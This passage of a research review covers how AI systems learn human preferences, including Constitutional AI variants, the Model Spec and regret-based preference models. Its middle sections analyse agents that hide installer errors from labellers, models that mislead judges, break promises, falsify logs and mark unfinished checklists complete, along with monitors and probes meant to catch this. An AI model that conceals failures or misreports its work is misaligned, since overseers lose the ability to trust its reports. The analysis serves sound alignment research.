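Cheng argues that preferences are too intertwined to specify. Whether a response is better depends on who is asking, what they know and what they will do with the answer, and the criteria affect each other. For example, the reader's expertise affects both the right level of detail and what counts as concise. Cheng infers that reducing all this to a choice between two responses loses information that no amount of data can restore. This goes too far, because if labellers followed the Boltzmann rule, unlimited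 comparisons would determine the value of every response up to a constant. The problem comes from labellers who depart from the rule rather than from the binary form of the label.

Cheng also says that prohibitions are discrete, independent of one another, checkable and stable across contexts. Some prohibitions fit this description. For example, a response either invents a citation or it doesn't. But whether a list of shoplifting methods assists a crime depends on the user, and only a judge who knows the relevant fact can check a factual claim. Labellers who miss a false claim when comparing two responses would miss it just as easily if someone asked them what was wrong.

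Cheng defends prohibitions with Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a universal claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. I doubt that this point favours prohibitions, because "Never describe shoplifting methods" is itself a universal claim about what people want. A shopkeeper who needs to know these methods in order to prevent theft is a counterexample.

Cheng's next premise is that prohibitions converge. Each new one only removes responses, so after enough of them, Cheng argues, whatever remains is roughly acceptable. The first step is true by definition, but the conclusion does not follow, because "I don't know" breaks almost no prohibition. Bai and colleagues use this answer as their example of an assistant that is harmless but completely useless. Cheng accepts part of the point, allowing that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to capture with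 negative rules, and proposes prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

As evidence, Cheng cites methods that learn largely or entirely from bad examples. One of them penalizes wrong answers to mathematics problems without rewarding right ones, and matches PPO. Since a computer can check those answers, the result has little bearing on how to interpret people. KTO, described in the previous section, trains on desirable responses as well as undesirable ones. Constitutional AI is also a mixed case, because its second stage uses judgments of which of two responses is better, and its helpfulness labels are ordinary human preferences. Cheng also attributes Claude's lower rate of sycophancy to its constitution, but Claude differs from other companies' models in many other ways.

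A rule gives reliable evidence when a judge can apply it without guessing at anyone's internal state. Many prohibitions meet this condition, and so do some positive rules, such as "answer in French if the user asks for French". But whether a response breaks the prohibition "don't be dismissive" depends heavily on how the reader takes the words.

### Principles from labellers' reasons

Developers can also derive principles from people who have judged real responses. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a labeller who compared two replies to the message "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely asked for clarification, and the labeller chose the longer one. The labeller explained in writing that the other reply seemed a little snarky, and that asking the user to rephrase "in English" was dismissive. Without that explanation, the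 choice might suggest a liking for detail.

Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses a language model to rewrite such reasons as general principles. It then groups similar principles, summarizes each group and scores the summaries by how well they predict the labellers' choices. The score is

correct predictions / (comparisons where the principle is relevant + 9).

The 9 lowers the score most for principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in the only case where it is relevant scores 10%, while one that is right in 80 of 100 relevant cases scores 73%. Half of the final ten principles came from these reasons. The other half came from a survey in the PRISM data set, in which people described how AI should behave in general.

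The survey covers matters that labellers rarely mention. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey answers but only 0.7% of the labellers' reasons, and words related to tone appeared in 25.5% of the answers and 3.6% of the reasons. Bell and colleagues explain that a principle models already follow rarely comes up when people compare the models' responses. Labellers' reasons, like their choices, therefore depend on what they saw.

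For comparison, the researchers built a second constitution with an earlier method, in which a language model guesses the principles behind people's choices from the choices alone. They recruited 101 people. Of the 51 who saw both constitutions in full, 41 preferred the grounded one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. The other 50 rated principles one at a time. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the two constitutions on most measures, and the earlier method's principles scored slightly higher on fairness.

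The preference for the full constitution doesn't show that the reasons helped, because the earlier method also lacked the survey. Separating the two effects would require a test with reasons but no survey. The participants' comments suggest that the survey mattered a great deal, since all 70 that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. Bell and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each constitution, and the two models scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, 11% of responses from the model trained on the grounded constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model.

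Bell and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions can explain the same choices equally well, and that stated reasons only narrow the range. They regard the output as a list of candidate constitutions for the people affected to discuss and approve. Those people could then correct the language model's reading of their reasons, a chance that Constitutional AI doesn't give its labellers or the people who wrote its principles.

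### Instructions as evidence of what people value

The October 2026 Model Spec applies similar reasoning to the user's own words. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. Within OpenAI's limits and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of that. In this report's terms, an instruction is usually strong evidence about a goal, but a person may give a poor instruction because they lack a relevant fact or haven't thought about the consequences.

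A model can then go wrong by following the words too literally and missing their purpose, or by deciding for itself what the user "really" wants. The new text, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, warns against both. For example, the model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI, including those in the Spec itself, so the model has to interpret its own rules in light of what their authors meant.

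日本時事新聞 describes a case where two instructions from one person conflict. A user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering it immediately and firmly refusing both count as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

The Spec also sets how much evidence it takes to change a default. Users can override some defaults only with an explicit instruction, and others when the context makes their wishes clear. Nobody in the conversation can override the top-level safety limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives an example of a default that needs an explicit request. A user can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks the user wants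 to hear it.

Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The lava cake example is fairly easy, since answering a question takes the user only a few seconds. An agent that works for hours while its user is asleep can't get an answer so quickly, so it has to rely more on its own guess about the user. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and that it is exploring new training methods to teach them its values.

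### Five methods compared

Each method in the table is in its standard form. Some of the variants described so far put one of the missing states back.

| Method | What the person gives | What the method assumes about them | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Demonstrations | The recorded situation settles the odds of each action | Knowledge the system can't observe; the goal behind the action |
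| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | They pursue a reward, choose better actions more often, and know what their actions lead to | False beliefs; short-sighted planning; changes in attention or mood |
| RLHF | Comparisons between responses | They choose the better response more often, with the same reliability for everyone | What they believe about the response; what they expected; fatigue; differences between people |
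| DPO | Comparisons between responses | The Bradley–Terry rule, as in RLHF | The same states as RLHF |
| AI feedback | Principles and limits, written in advance | The judging model understands what the authors meant and what the user wants | The authors' views on cases they didn't foresee; the user's actual goal and beliefs |

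## Beliefs about what the AI has done

The assumption that labellers know what they are judging is least likely to hold when they cannot see part of the assistant's work. A ChatGPT user, for example, may give an answer a thumbs up without seeing the web pages the system consulted.

In this situation the labeller has partial observability. They receive an observation o, such as a log or a summary, in place of the full trajectory ξ, and several trajectories may lead to the same o, which the labeller can't tell apart by looking harder. A labeller can also misjudge a trajectory they see in full. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where the labeller can read every line but may lack the skill to tell whether the proof is correct. No change to the display would help with the proof, although making depth easier to see was enough to fix the problem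 with the robot hand.

### When hiding an error pays

*When Your AIs Deceive You* works out the consequences in a small example. An AI agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. It can stop there, or it can run the installer normally, which logs either a success or an error. It can also run the installer with a short addition to the command (2>/dev/null) that discards error messages, so that the labeller, who sees only the log, would see a success but no trace of a failure.

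| What happens after the drivers are in place | What the log shows about CUDA | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Nothing | 1 |
| The installation succeeds, with or without the extra instruction | Success | 11 |
| The installation fails with normal logging | Error | −4 |
| The installation fails and the agent hides the error | Nothing | −4 − r |

Here r is how much the labeller dislikes the concealment itself, on top of the failure.

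A log that doesn't mention CUDA has two possible explanations. Let h be the probability that the labeller gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log, and 1 − h the probability that the agent simply stopped. The silent log then looks to the labeller as if it is worth

h(−4 − r) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h(5 + r).

A visible error is worth −4. Since a successful installation looks the same either way, hiding errors pays whenever the silent log looks better than the error message:

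1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or h < 5/(5 + r).

The threshold is 83% for r = 1 and 50% for r = 5. So a labeller with r = 1 who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still rewards concealment, because an error message would prove that the installation failed, while a silent log leaves a 20% chance that it didn't.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, r = 1 and h = 50%. The true average return is 3.5 for installing normally, 3 for installing with errors hidden and 1 for stopping. A labeller judging from the logs would estimate these averages as 3.5, 4.5 and −2. RLHF trains the agent on the labeller's comparisons, so the agent learns to hide errors. In simulations with many values of r and h, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the formula predicted.

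More suspicion would fix the problem in this case, but it can cause a different one. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop, because a normal attempt returns −2.5 on average. But a labeller with h = 90% values the silent log that follows stopping at −4.4, which is worse than an error message. RLHF then trains the agent to attempt an installation that will very likely fail, because the resulting log shows that no error was hidden.

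Making the labeller less suspicious of silence wouldn't help either. If the AI attempts a task and hides any errors, the log shows either a success or the same thing it would show if the AI had stopped. To a labeller who sees only logs, attempting with errors hidden therefore always looks better on average than stopping. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the right choice, but ordinary RLHF never trains the AI to stop, whatever the labeller believes about silence.

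### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To define the two failures, let G be the true return of a trajectory and G_obs the return that the labeller expects after seeing the observation. If each trajectory always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to an additive constant. Let J(π) and J_obs(π) be the averages of G and G_obs over the trajectories that a policy π produces. A trajectory's overestimation error is max(G_obs − G, 0), and its underestimation error is max(G − G_obs, 0). E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under π.

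A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it makes the labeller overestimate more (a higher E⁺) and looks better to the labeller (a higher J_obs). Hiding CUDA errors in the even-odds example raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5.

A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It corrects the labeller's underestimates but loses more than the correction is worth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* compares this to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan what comes next. The near-hopeless CUDA installation is an example, since it lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to zero and makes the outcome worse.

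A second installation task can produce both failures. The agent has installed the programming language Python and should now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Normal logging reports only errors, so a silent log can mean either that NumPy is in place or that the agent never tried to install it. A verbose option also reports successes, but its output is long and the user would rather not see it. Suppose that installation succeeds half the time and the long output carries a penalty of 1. The agent then learns to skip the installation and get credit for it if the labeller thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, and to use the verbose option if the labeller is more sceptical. The best policy is a normal installation, but ordinary RLHF never learns it, because at best it leaves the same log as doing nothing and at worst it leaves an error.

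The paper's main theorem is that these examples are typical. Suppose a policy π* is truly the best but doesn't look the best to the labeller, while π_obs looks the best but truly isn't. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The proof is short. By definition,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

for any policy. Since π_obs looks better than π* and is worse, the left-hand side is larger for π_obs, and therefore

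E⁺(π_obs) − E⁻(π_obs) > E⁺(π*) − E⁻(π*).

This is possible only if π_obs has a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻. Having a larger E⁺ while appearing better is deceptive inflation, and having a smaller E⁻ while earning a lower true return is overjustification. An agent that skips the NumPy installation when the labeller is trusting meets both definitions, because its E⁺ is 4.5 rather than 0 and its E⁻ is 0 rather than 0.25.

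Under this definition, an agent can be deceptive without intending anything or representing what the labeller believes. For example, it can learn by trial and error to run a command that removes evidence of failure from the log. The theorem does not show how often such policies arise or how much harm they do, but it narrows down what a developer has to look for in a policy that scores well for the wrong reasons.

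The gap between J_obs and J closes without better observations in one case, when the labeller knows exactly which policy produced the trajectories, understands the environment perfectly and reasons by Bayes' rule. The labeller's overestimates and underestimates then cancel out on average. Such a labeller could evaluate a policy without observing anything. Real labellers don't know the policy, which keeps changing during training.

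DPO has the same problem, because its implicit reward also matches G_obs when labellers see only part of what happened.

### What a known belief recovers

*When Your AIs Deceive You* also asks how much an algorithm could learn if it knew the labeller's beliefs exactly. It collects them in a belief matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Each entry is the probability that the labeller gives to that trajectory after that observation. For the CUDA example, once the drivers are in place, the matrix is:

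| Log | Stopped | Failed, hidden | Failed, logged | Succeeded, normal logging | Succeeded, errors would have been hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about CUDA | 1 − h | h | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Success | 0 | 0 | 0 | w | 1 − w |

Multiplying B by G, the list of true returns, gives the return the labeller expects given each log. If the labeller follows the Boltzmann rule using these expected returns instead of the true ones, unlimited comparisons determine B·G up to a constant. The algorithm must then recover G from B·G.

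It can't always do so. Adding any G′ that averages to zero under every row of the matrix (B·G′ = 0) to the true returns doesn't change any comparison. Suppose w = 1/2 in the success row. Both kinds of success have a true return of 11, but the labeller would make the same choices if success with errors hidden were worth 111 and success with normal logging were worth −89, because the average is still 11. An agent trained on those values would hide its errors, even though the algorithm had an exact model of the labeller.

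Not every such G′ is possible, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for the situations along the way. The paper calls the set of changes that satisfy both conditions the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ. Here ker B is the set of changes that B sends to zero, and im Γ is the set of returns that some reward could produce.

The second condition does useful work in the NumPy example. The silent log covers two trajectories, one where the agent stops after installing Python and one where it goes on to install NumPy. The labeller can't tell them apart, but the value of the first follows from three other trajectories that each have a distinctive log:

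stop after Python = (Python, then a failed NumPy attempt) − (a failed NumPy attempt without Python) + (stop at once).

The rewards for the failed attempt cancel, which leaves the value of having Python. The silent log's average then gives the value of a successful NumPy installation, and no ambiguity remains. The calculation works only if a failed attempt has the same reward with and without Python, so it fails if a person's judgement of a failure depends on what came before it.

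The paper tested the idea on four versions of the two tasks, using a simulated labeller whose exact choice probabilities were available to the algorithm:

| Task and chance of success | Labeller's reading of a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the belief matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Makes a near-hopeless attempt | Stops (best) |
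| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Skips the installation | Installs normally (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Uses the verbose option | Installs normally (best) |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and modelling the belief led to the best policy in three. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. In the second CUDA case, it predicts that ambiguity remains, and the paper attributes the good result to luck. The experiments are a proof of concept, with a handful of possible trajectories and no human labellers.

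An approximate belief matrix can be good enough when the true matrix leaves no ambiguity. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred returns satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q,

where G̃ is the inferred return and Q is a number that depends on the true matrix. Halving the error in the belief therefore halves the bound. But Q can be very large if the labeller's beliefs barely distinguish some returns from others, and then even a small mistake about the labeller may matter a great deal. When ambiguity does remain, knowing the belief is no guarantee of improvement. The paper constructs a case in which some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than ignoring the labeller's beliefs altogether.

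The larger obstacle is writing the matrix down. The matrix needs a column for every possible trajectory, its entries differ between people, and people don't hold probabilities over complete histories of a computer system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that beliefs specified by hand don't carry over to the open-ended interactions in which language-model agents work.

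### Features instead of whole trajectories

Lang and Forré respond to the first of these difficulties by describing beliefs in terms of features, the higher-level properties that a person cares about. For code, the features might be whether it runs, how simple it is and whether it has a security vulnerability. Let λᵢ(ξ) be how strongly feature i is really present in trajectory ξ, εᵢ(o) how strongly the labeller believes it is present after seeing o, and Rᵢ how much they value it. Then

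true return: G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) Rᵢ,

labeller's evaluation: G_obs(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ.

The same values Rᵢ appear in both lines. An algorithm given the labeller's beliefs can estimate the values from the second line and then use them in the first. This covers labellers who see the whole trajectory but misunderstand it, as well as those who don't see all of it, because ε can differ from λ in both cases.

In one example, a labeller rates a piece of code +2 because it runs, overlooking a security hole. The algorithm learns that working code is worth +2 but learns nothing about vulnerabilities, and a reward function that gives them positive value would fit the feedback equally well. The labeller then notices a hole in a second piece of working code and rates it −3. The difference implies that a vulnerability is worth −5, so the algorithm can revise the first piece's value from +2 to −3, against the labeller's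 own rating.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity of this kind. This holds if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the labeller believes they have seen. Labellers don't have to catch every flaw, but they must recognize each type of flaw in some examples, and those examples must vary enough to separate it from other features. This is much easier to achieve than perfect supervision, but feedback still can't reveal how people would value a type of flaw that no labeller ever notices.

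Prior knowledge can reduce the number of examples needed. In another illustration, a storyteller wants to know how a child feels about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The child's ratings of four well-chosen stories determine these four preferences. Only three stories are needed if the storyteller already knows that a child who likes scary stories dislikes moral lessons to the same degree.

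A complete model still requires the right list of features, and nobody has one for a real person. So Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model covers another if, for every set of values allowed in the second model, some set of values in the first produces the same returns on all trajectories and the same feedback on all observations. A covering model can use entirely different features from the person's own. If it is also complete, any values that fit the feedback in the covering model give the correct return.

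In one example, a person watches a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid from below, so they can tell which column each is in, but not which row. The person wants the hand to press the button when directly above it, and thinks of the two as being in the "same square", "next to" each other or "diagonally opposite", regardless of direction. An algorithm with a separate entry for each of the sixteen arrangements can cover this person's model. If the algorithm is restricted to rewards that depend on a press and treat rotated and mirrored arrangements alike, the person's feedback leaves no ambiguity. Without the symmetry restriction, the algorithm can reward pressing in one arrangement and penalize pressing in its mirror image by the same amount without contradicting the feedback.

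As the example suggests, a more flexible model is more likely to cover whoever is giving the feedback, but it also tends to be more ambiguous. A covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Lang and Forré suggest that the features could come from the internal representations of a large language model, an idea that is discussed in a later section.

All of this work is theoretical, with no experiments on people or trained models, and Lang and Forré describe their practical proposal as preliminary. The theory assumes that the covering is exact, that people value features additively, and that the labeller gives each observation an exact score. If the labeller gives comparisons instead of scores, the learned evaluation includes an unknown constant, which breaks the guarantee for the features of a language model. How much this would matter in practice is unknown.

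### Do trained models mislead their judges?

The best-known attempt to test this with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Human judges then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

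After RLHF, the judges approved more answers, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. In question answering, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with one trained on general chatbot preferences. In programming, it rose from 30% to 48%. The judges weren't making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the RLHF-trained model's programs. Some of its wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote.

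There is good reason not to rely on these figures, although they look like a laboratory measurement of deceptive inflation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found what they call major bugs, which made the training both unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question whether this study showed it happening under standard training. Apart from these bugs, the programming experiment also differed from ordinary RLHF because it rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which Wen and colleagues used as a stand-in for human judgement.

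*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of a model that held opposite beliefs about what its grader and the leadership wanted. One version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership demanded honesty. The other believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A checkpoint from early in reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second. The gap was much wider for a late checkpoint, which broke the promise 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A test of whether the model would falsify a log showed the same pattern.

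One would expect this if training gradually ties behaviour to whatever earns a good grade. But the beliefs in this experiment are the model's, and the experiment doesn't measure whether any grader was fooled. Lang and Forré cite another experiment, with a simulated evaluator, in which a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete. Together these results make it plausible that models exploit gaps in what a grader sees, but they don't replace the human error rates that Wen and colleagues set out to measure.

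### Letting labellers see more or ask more

Correcting the labeller's belief may be simpler than modelling it. If the CUDA log included the command itself, the labeller could distinguish an agent that stopped from one that hid a failure, and ordinary RLHF would favour the right one. But logs can run to thousands of lines, and the labeller was given a short summary to avoid reading them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* suggests combining a few slow judgements based on full information with many quicker ones.

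Another option is to change the reward model's input. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model may receive the full trajectory while the labeller sees only the log, so it learns to associate the labeller's approval with events the labeller didn't know about. For cases where information is missing from the log, Lang and Forré propose training the reward model on the log alone, then applying it to full trajectories. It could learn from errors visible in the logs that failures are bad, then recognize failures in the full trajectories that the logs omit. Whether a reward model would generalize this way is an empirical question.

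Li and colleagues use a second model, the monitor, to examine the agent's whole trajectory and write a critique whenever it finds deception. A third model, the verifier, checks the critique against the trajectory and reduces the agent's reward if the accusation holds up. The monitor gains a fixed amount c for exposing real deception and loses the same amount for a false accusation or a missed case. The researchers train the monitor and the agent together, updating the monitor faster so that it keeps up with new forms of deception.

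In the CUDA example, with even odds of success, r = 1 and h = 50%, hiding errors looks better than normal logging by 1 point on average. Half of all attempts fail, so a penalty of more than 2 for each exposed concealment removes the advantage. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the outcome is free of deception if the penalties outweigh what the agent gains from the labeller's errors. The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if the verifier's expected scores are wrong by less than c/2 and the penalties meet a slightly stronger condition.

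The experiments tested the method on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, well below frontier size, in role-playing, web search and online shopping tasks. Compared with the strongest alternative, the method reduced deception by 26% more and raised the rate of completing tasks without deception by up to 39.8%. The gains persisted when the monitor was noticeably less capable than the agent. This is encouraging for events that the trajectory records but the labeller doesn't see, but less so for flaws that the verifier doesn't understand either, because the verifier could then reject a correct accusation.

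Labellers can also be given help with understanding the AI's work. Lang and Forré cite a study in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also cite studies in which two models argued opposite sides in front of a human judge. In reading-comprehension tests, training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. However, a critique may be wrong or misleading, and a labeller who needed help with the answer may be unable to judge the critique.

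A labeller might also ask the system directly what happened, which replaces a model of the labeller's beliefs with a model of the AI's. In the CUDA example, the agent may have internal information that the installation failed, even if the log doesn't show it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting such information "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. The natural approach is to train a reporter, a component that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions about what happened. But developers can only train it on questions whose answers they can check. On those questions, a reporter that gives the system's own information and one that predicts what a well-informed labeller would believe give the same answers. They differ only where the labeller would be wrong, which is where the reporter is needed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* described the problem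 as unsolved in 2024, and noted that a solution would also have to translate the system's concepts into human ones.

Researchers have had some success with probes, small classifiers that read a specific fact from a network's internal activity. One probe had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. When Wen and colleagues tried it on their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. They concluded that success with planted deception may not carry over to deception that arises by accident. The doubts about their training apply here too. Another possible explanation is that a small model that can't solve a problem has no internal record that its answer is wrong.

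In 2026, developers were working on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. With such tools, labellers wouldn't need a separate probe for each question. If the log showed nothing about the installation, a labeller could read a description of what the agent represented about it. This could help with events the labeller didn't see, and developers can test it by staging failures and checking whether the descriptions mention them. But when the labeller doesn't understand the work, the description may also sound right without being right, and developers would have to model what the labeller believes about the description too.

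## Expectations about what will happen next

A labeller who knows what an AI system did may still have to guess what will happen next. Someone comparing two excerpts from a chess game judges from the final positions who is likely to win, even if neither excerpt ends in checkmate. The evaluators in the 2017 robot experiments made similar forecasts, but the algorithm modelled each choice as a response to the rewards inside the clips. Marklund and Van Roy point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) that the rewards learned in those experiments came to reflect rewards the evaluators anticipated.

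### Three ways to score a clip

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues criticize the usual practice of scoring a clip by its summed rewards, or partial return. In their example, clip A shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In clip B, a car heading for a wall swerves and only scrapes it. Clip A has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, but they suspect that most people would prefer clip B.

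They propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. V\*(s) is the return a perfect agent would earn from situation s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in that situation and then acting perfectly. The difference Q\* − V\*, called the advantage, is zero for the best action and negative for any other. A clip's regret is the total shortfall over its steps.

A perfect agent may be the wrong standard if the labeller doubts that the actual agent will drive well afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the perfect policy with b, the policy that the labeller believes the agent will follow after training.

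| Model | Score of a clip | What the labeller judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s, a) | The rewards in the clip |
| Regret | Σ [Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)] | The decisions, if the agent acts perfectly afterwards |
| Belief-based | Σ [Qᵇ(s, a) − Vᵇ(s)] | The decisions, if the agent afterwards acts as the labeller expects |

Each sum runs over the steps of the clip, without discounting. All three models keep the Boltzmann rule, so the probability of choosing A over B is σ(β[score(A) − score(B)]).

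When every action has only one possible result, most of the terms in the regret score cancel, leaving

rewards in the clip + V\*(last situation) − V\*(first situation).

Suppose a scrape loses 5 points and a crash loses 100. Clip A starts in safety and ends when a crash has become unavoidable, so its score is 0 − 100 − 0 = −100. Clip B starts where even a perfect driver would scrape the wall, and it ends in safety. Its score is −5 + 0 − (−5) = 0, the best possible.

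A bad decision can turn out well by chance. If a $2 lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million, buying it loses $1 on average. A clip in which the ticket wins has a very large partial return, but its regret score is still −1.

The three scores lead to the same choices if both clips start in the same situation, every action has only one possible result, and both clips run to the end of the task. These conditions hold when developers treat a chatbot's whole response to a prompt as a single step with nothing after it. The scores can lead to different choices when labellers judge an agent partway through a task, or when a user has yet to act on a chatbot's advice.

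### Which score fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who watched a delivery van move around a grid. The participants first learned what each event was worth in dollars, so the researchers knew the true reward and could test how well each model predicted the choices. The regret model predicted them best, with an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. It gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return, so neither model predicts individual choices well.

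The regret model also produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the other model when the algorithm had few comparisons to learn from. With the largest data sets, both models produced near-optimal behaviour.

One reason for the difference is that partial return can leave the goal ambiguous. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect a comparison between clips of equal length, but it can reverse the goal of a task that ends on success. A robot that loses a point per step will hurry to finish, while one that gains a point per step will avoid finishing. Regret-based choices distinguish the two cases because the best actions differ. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons determine which policies are best.

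If labellers judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, it will learn the advantage and use it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. Marklund and Van Roy show that it doesn't change which policy is best, provided that the labellers understand the environment correctly and the environment stays the same. If a road closes, however, the learned reward will still favour turning into it, because the advantage includes the value of what used to happen after the turn.

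*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses the regret model to train a policy without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Under the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning, the advantage is simply log π(a | s). Putting this into the choice rule with β = 1 gives

P(A over B) = σ(Σ log π(a | s) over clip A − Σ log π(a | s) over clip B).

The algorithm adjusts π until these probabilities fit the labels. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adds a KL penalty to the algorithm, which turns the advantage into λ log(π/π_ref). For a single-step response, this gives the DPO loss again.

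Contrastive preference learning relies on the assumption that labellers can tell good decisions from bad ones. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less accurate for tasks in which people have less expertise, which are often the tasks they want an AI's help with.

### Separating the goal from the forecast

Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which a labeller's forecast is wrong. A robot is looking for treasure in a grid. In clip A it takes one step to the left edge, and in clip B it takes two steps towards the treasure. The left edge is a dead end, but the labeller thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers clip A. An algorithm that models the edge correctly, and assumes the labeller does too, will infer that the labeller wants the robot at the left edge.

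Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, scores a clip as

Σ r(s, a) + V(last situation),

where V is the labeller's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The algorithm fits r and V together, then trains the agent on r alone. In the example, V absorbs the false belief that the treasure is close to the left edge, and r still says that the labeller wants the treasure.

The separation is possible because V depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same place, V cancels and the choice between them depends only on r. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two conditions, any r and V that fit all of a labeller's preferences between clips give the right goal. First, some reward function must describe what the labeller wants in the long run. Second, the labeller must compare clips by imagining how each would continue, using the same picture of the agent and the environment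 every time. That picture can be false, but where a clip ends must not affect the imagined future forever.

A test of the idea used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the forecasts had more weight relative to the rewards, and faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same place.

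This model is more robust than the other two. It also recovers the goal of a labeller who judges by partial return, since V can be zero everywhere. But it can fail if the labeller judges decisions by regret and misunderstands the environment, because r then includes some of that misunderstanding.

The assumption that the labeller's beliefs about the future stay fixed is also a strong one. Someone who watches a car weave between lanes learns something about the driver, and will expect the car to do worse afterwards than a steady car at the same point on the road. But a V that depends only on the last situation is the same for both cars. Marklund and Van Roy suggest letting the labeller's beliefs change with what the clip shows, but leave this for later work.

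### What the labeller thinks the agent can do

Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one away from it. Suppose a clip shows the car driving perfectly along the cliff. A labeller who expects such driving to continue will prefer the short road. But if the trained car sometimes swerves, the longer road would have been the better choice, because the car could go over the edge if it follows the labeller's preference.

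A small decision problem makes this exact. The agent first chooses between a safe action, which leads to a return of 0, and a risky one, after which it must act again. A correct second action earns 1 and a mistake costs 1. If the agent errs with probability p, the risky action is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p,

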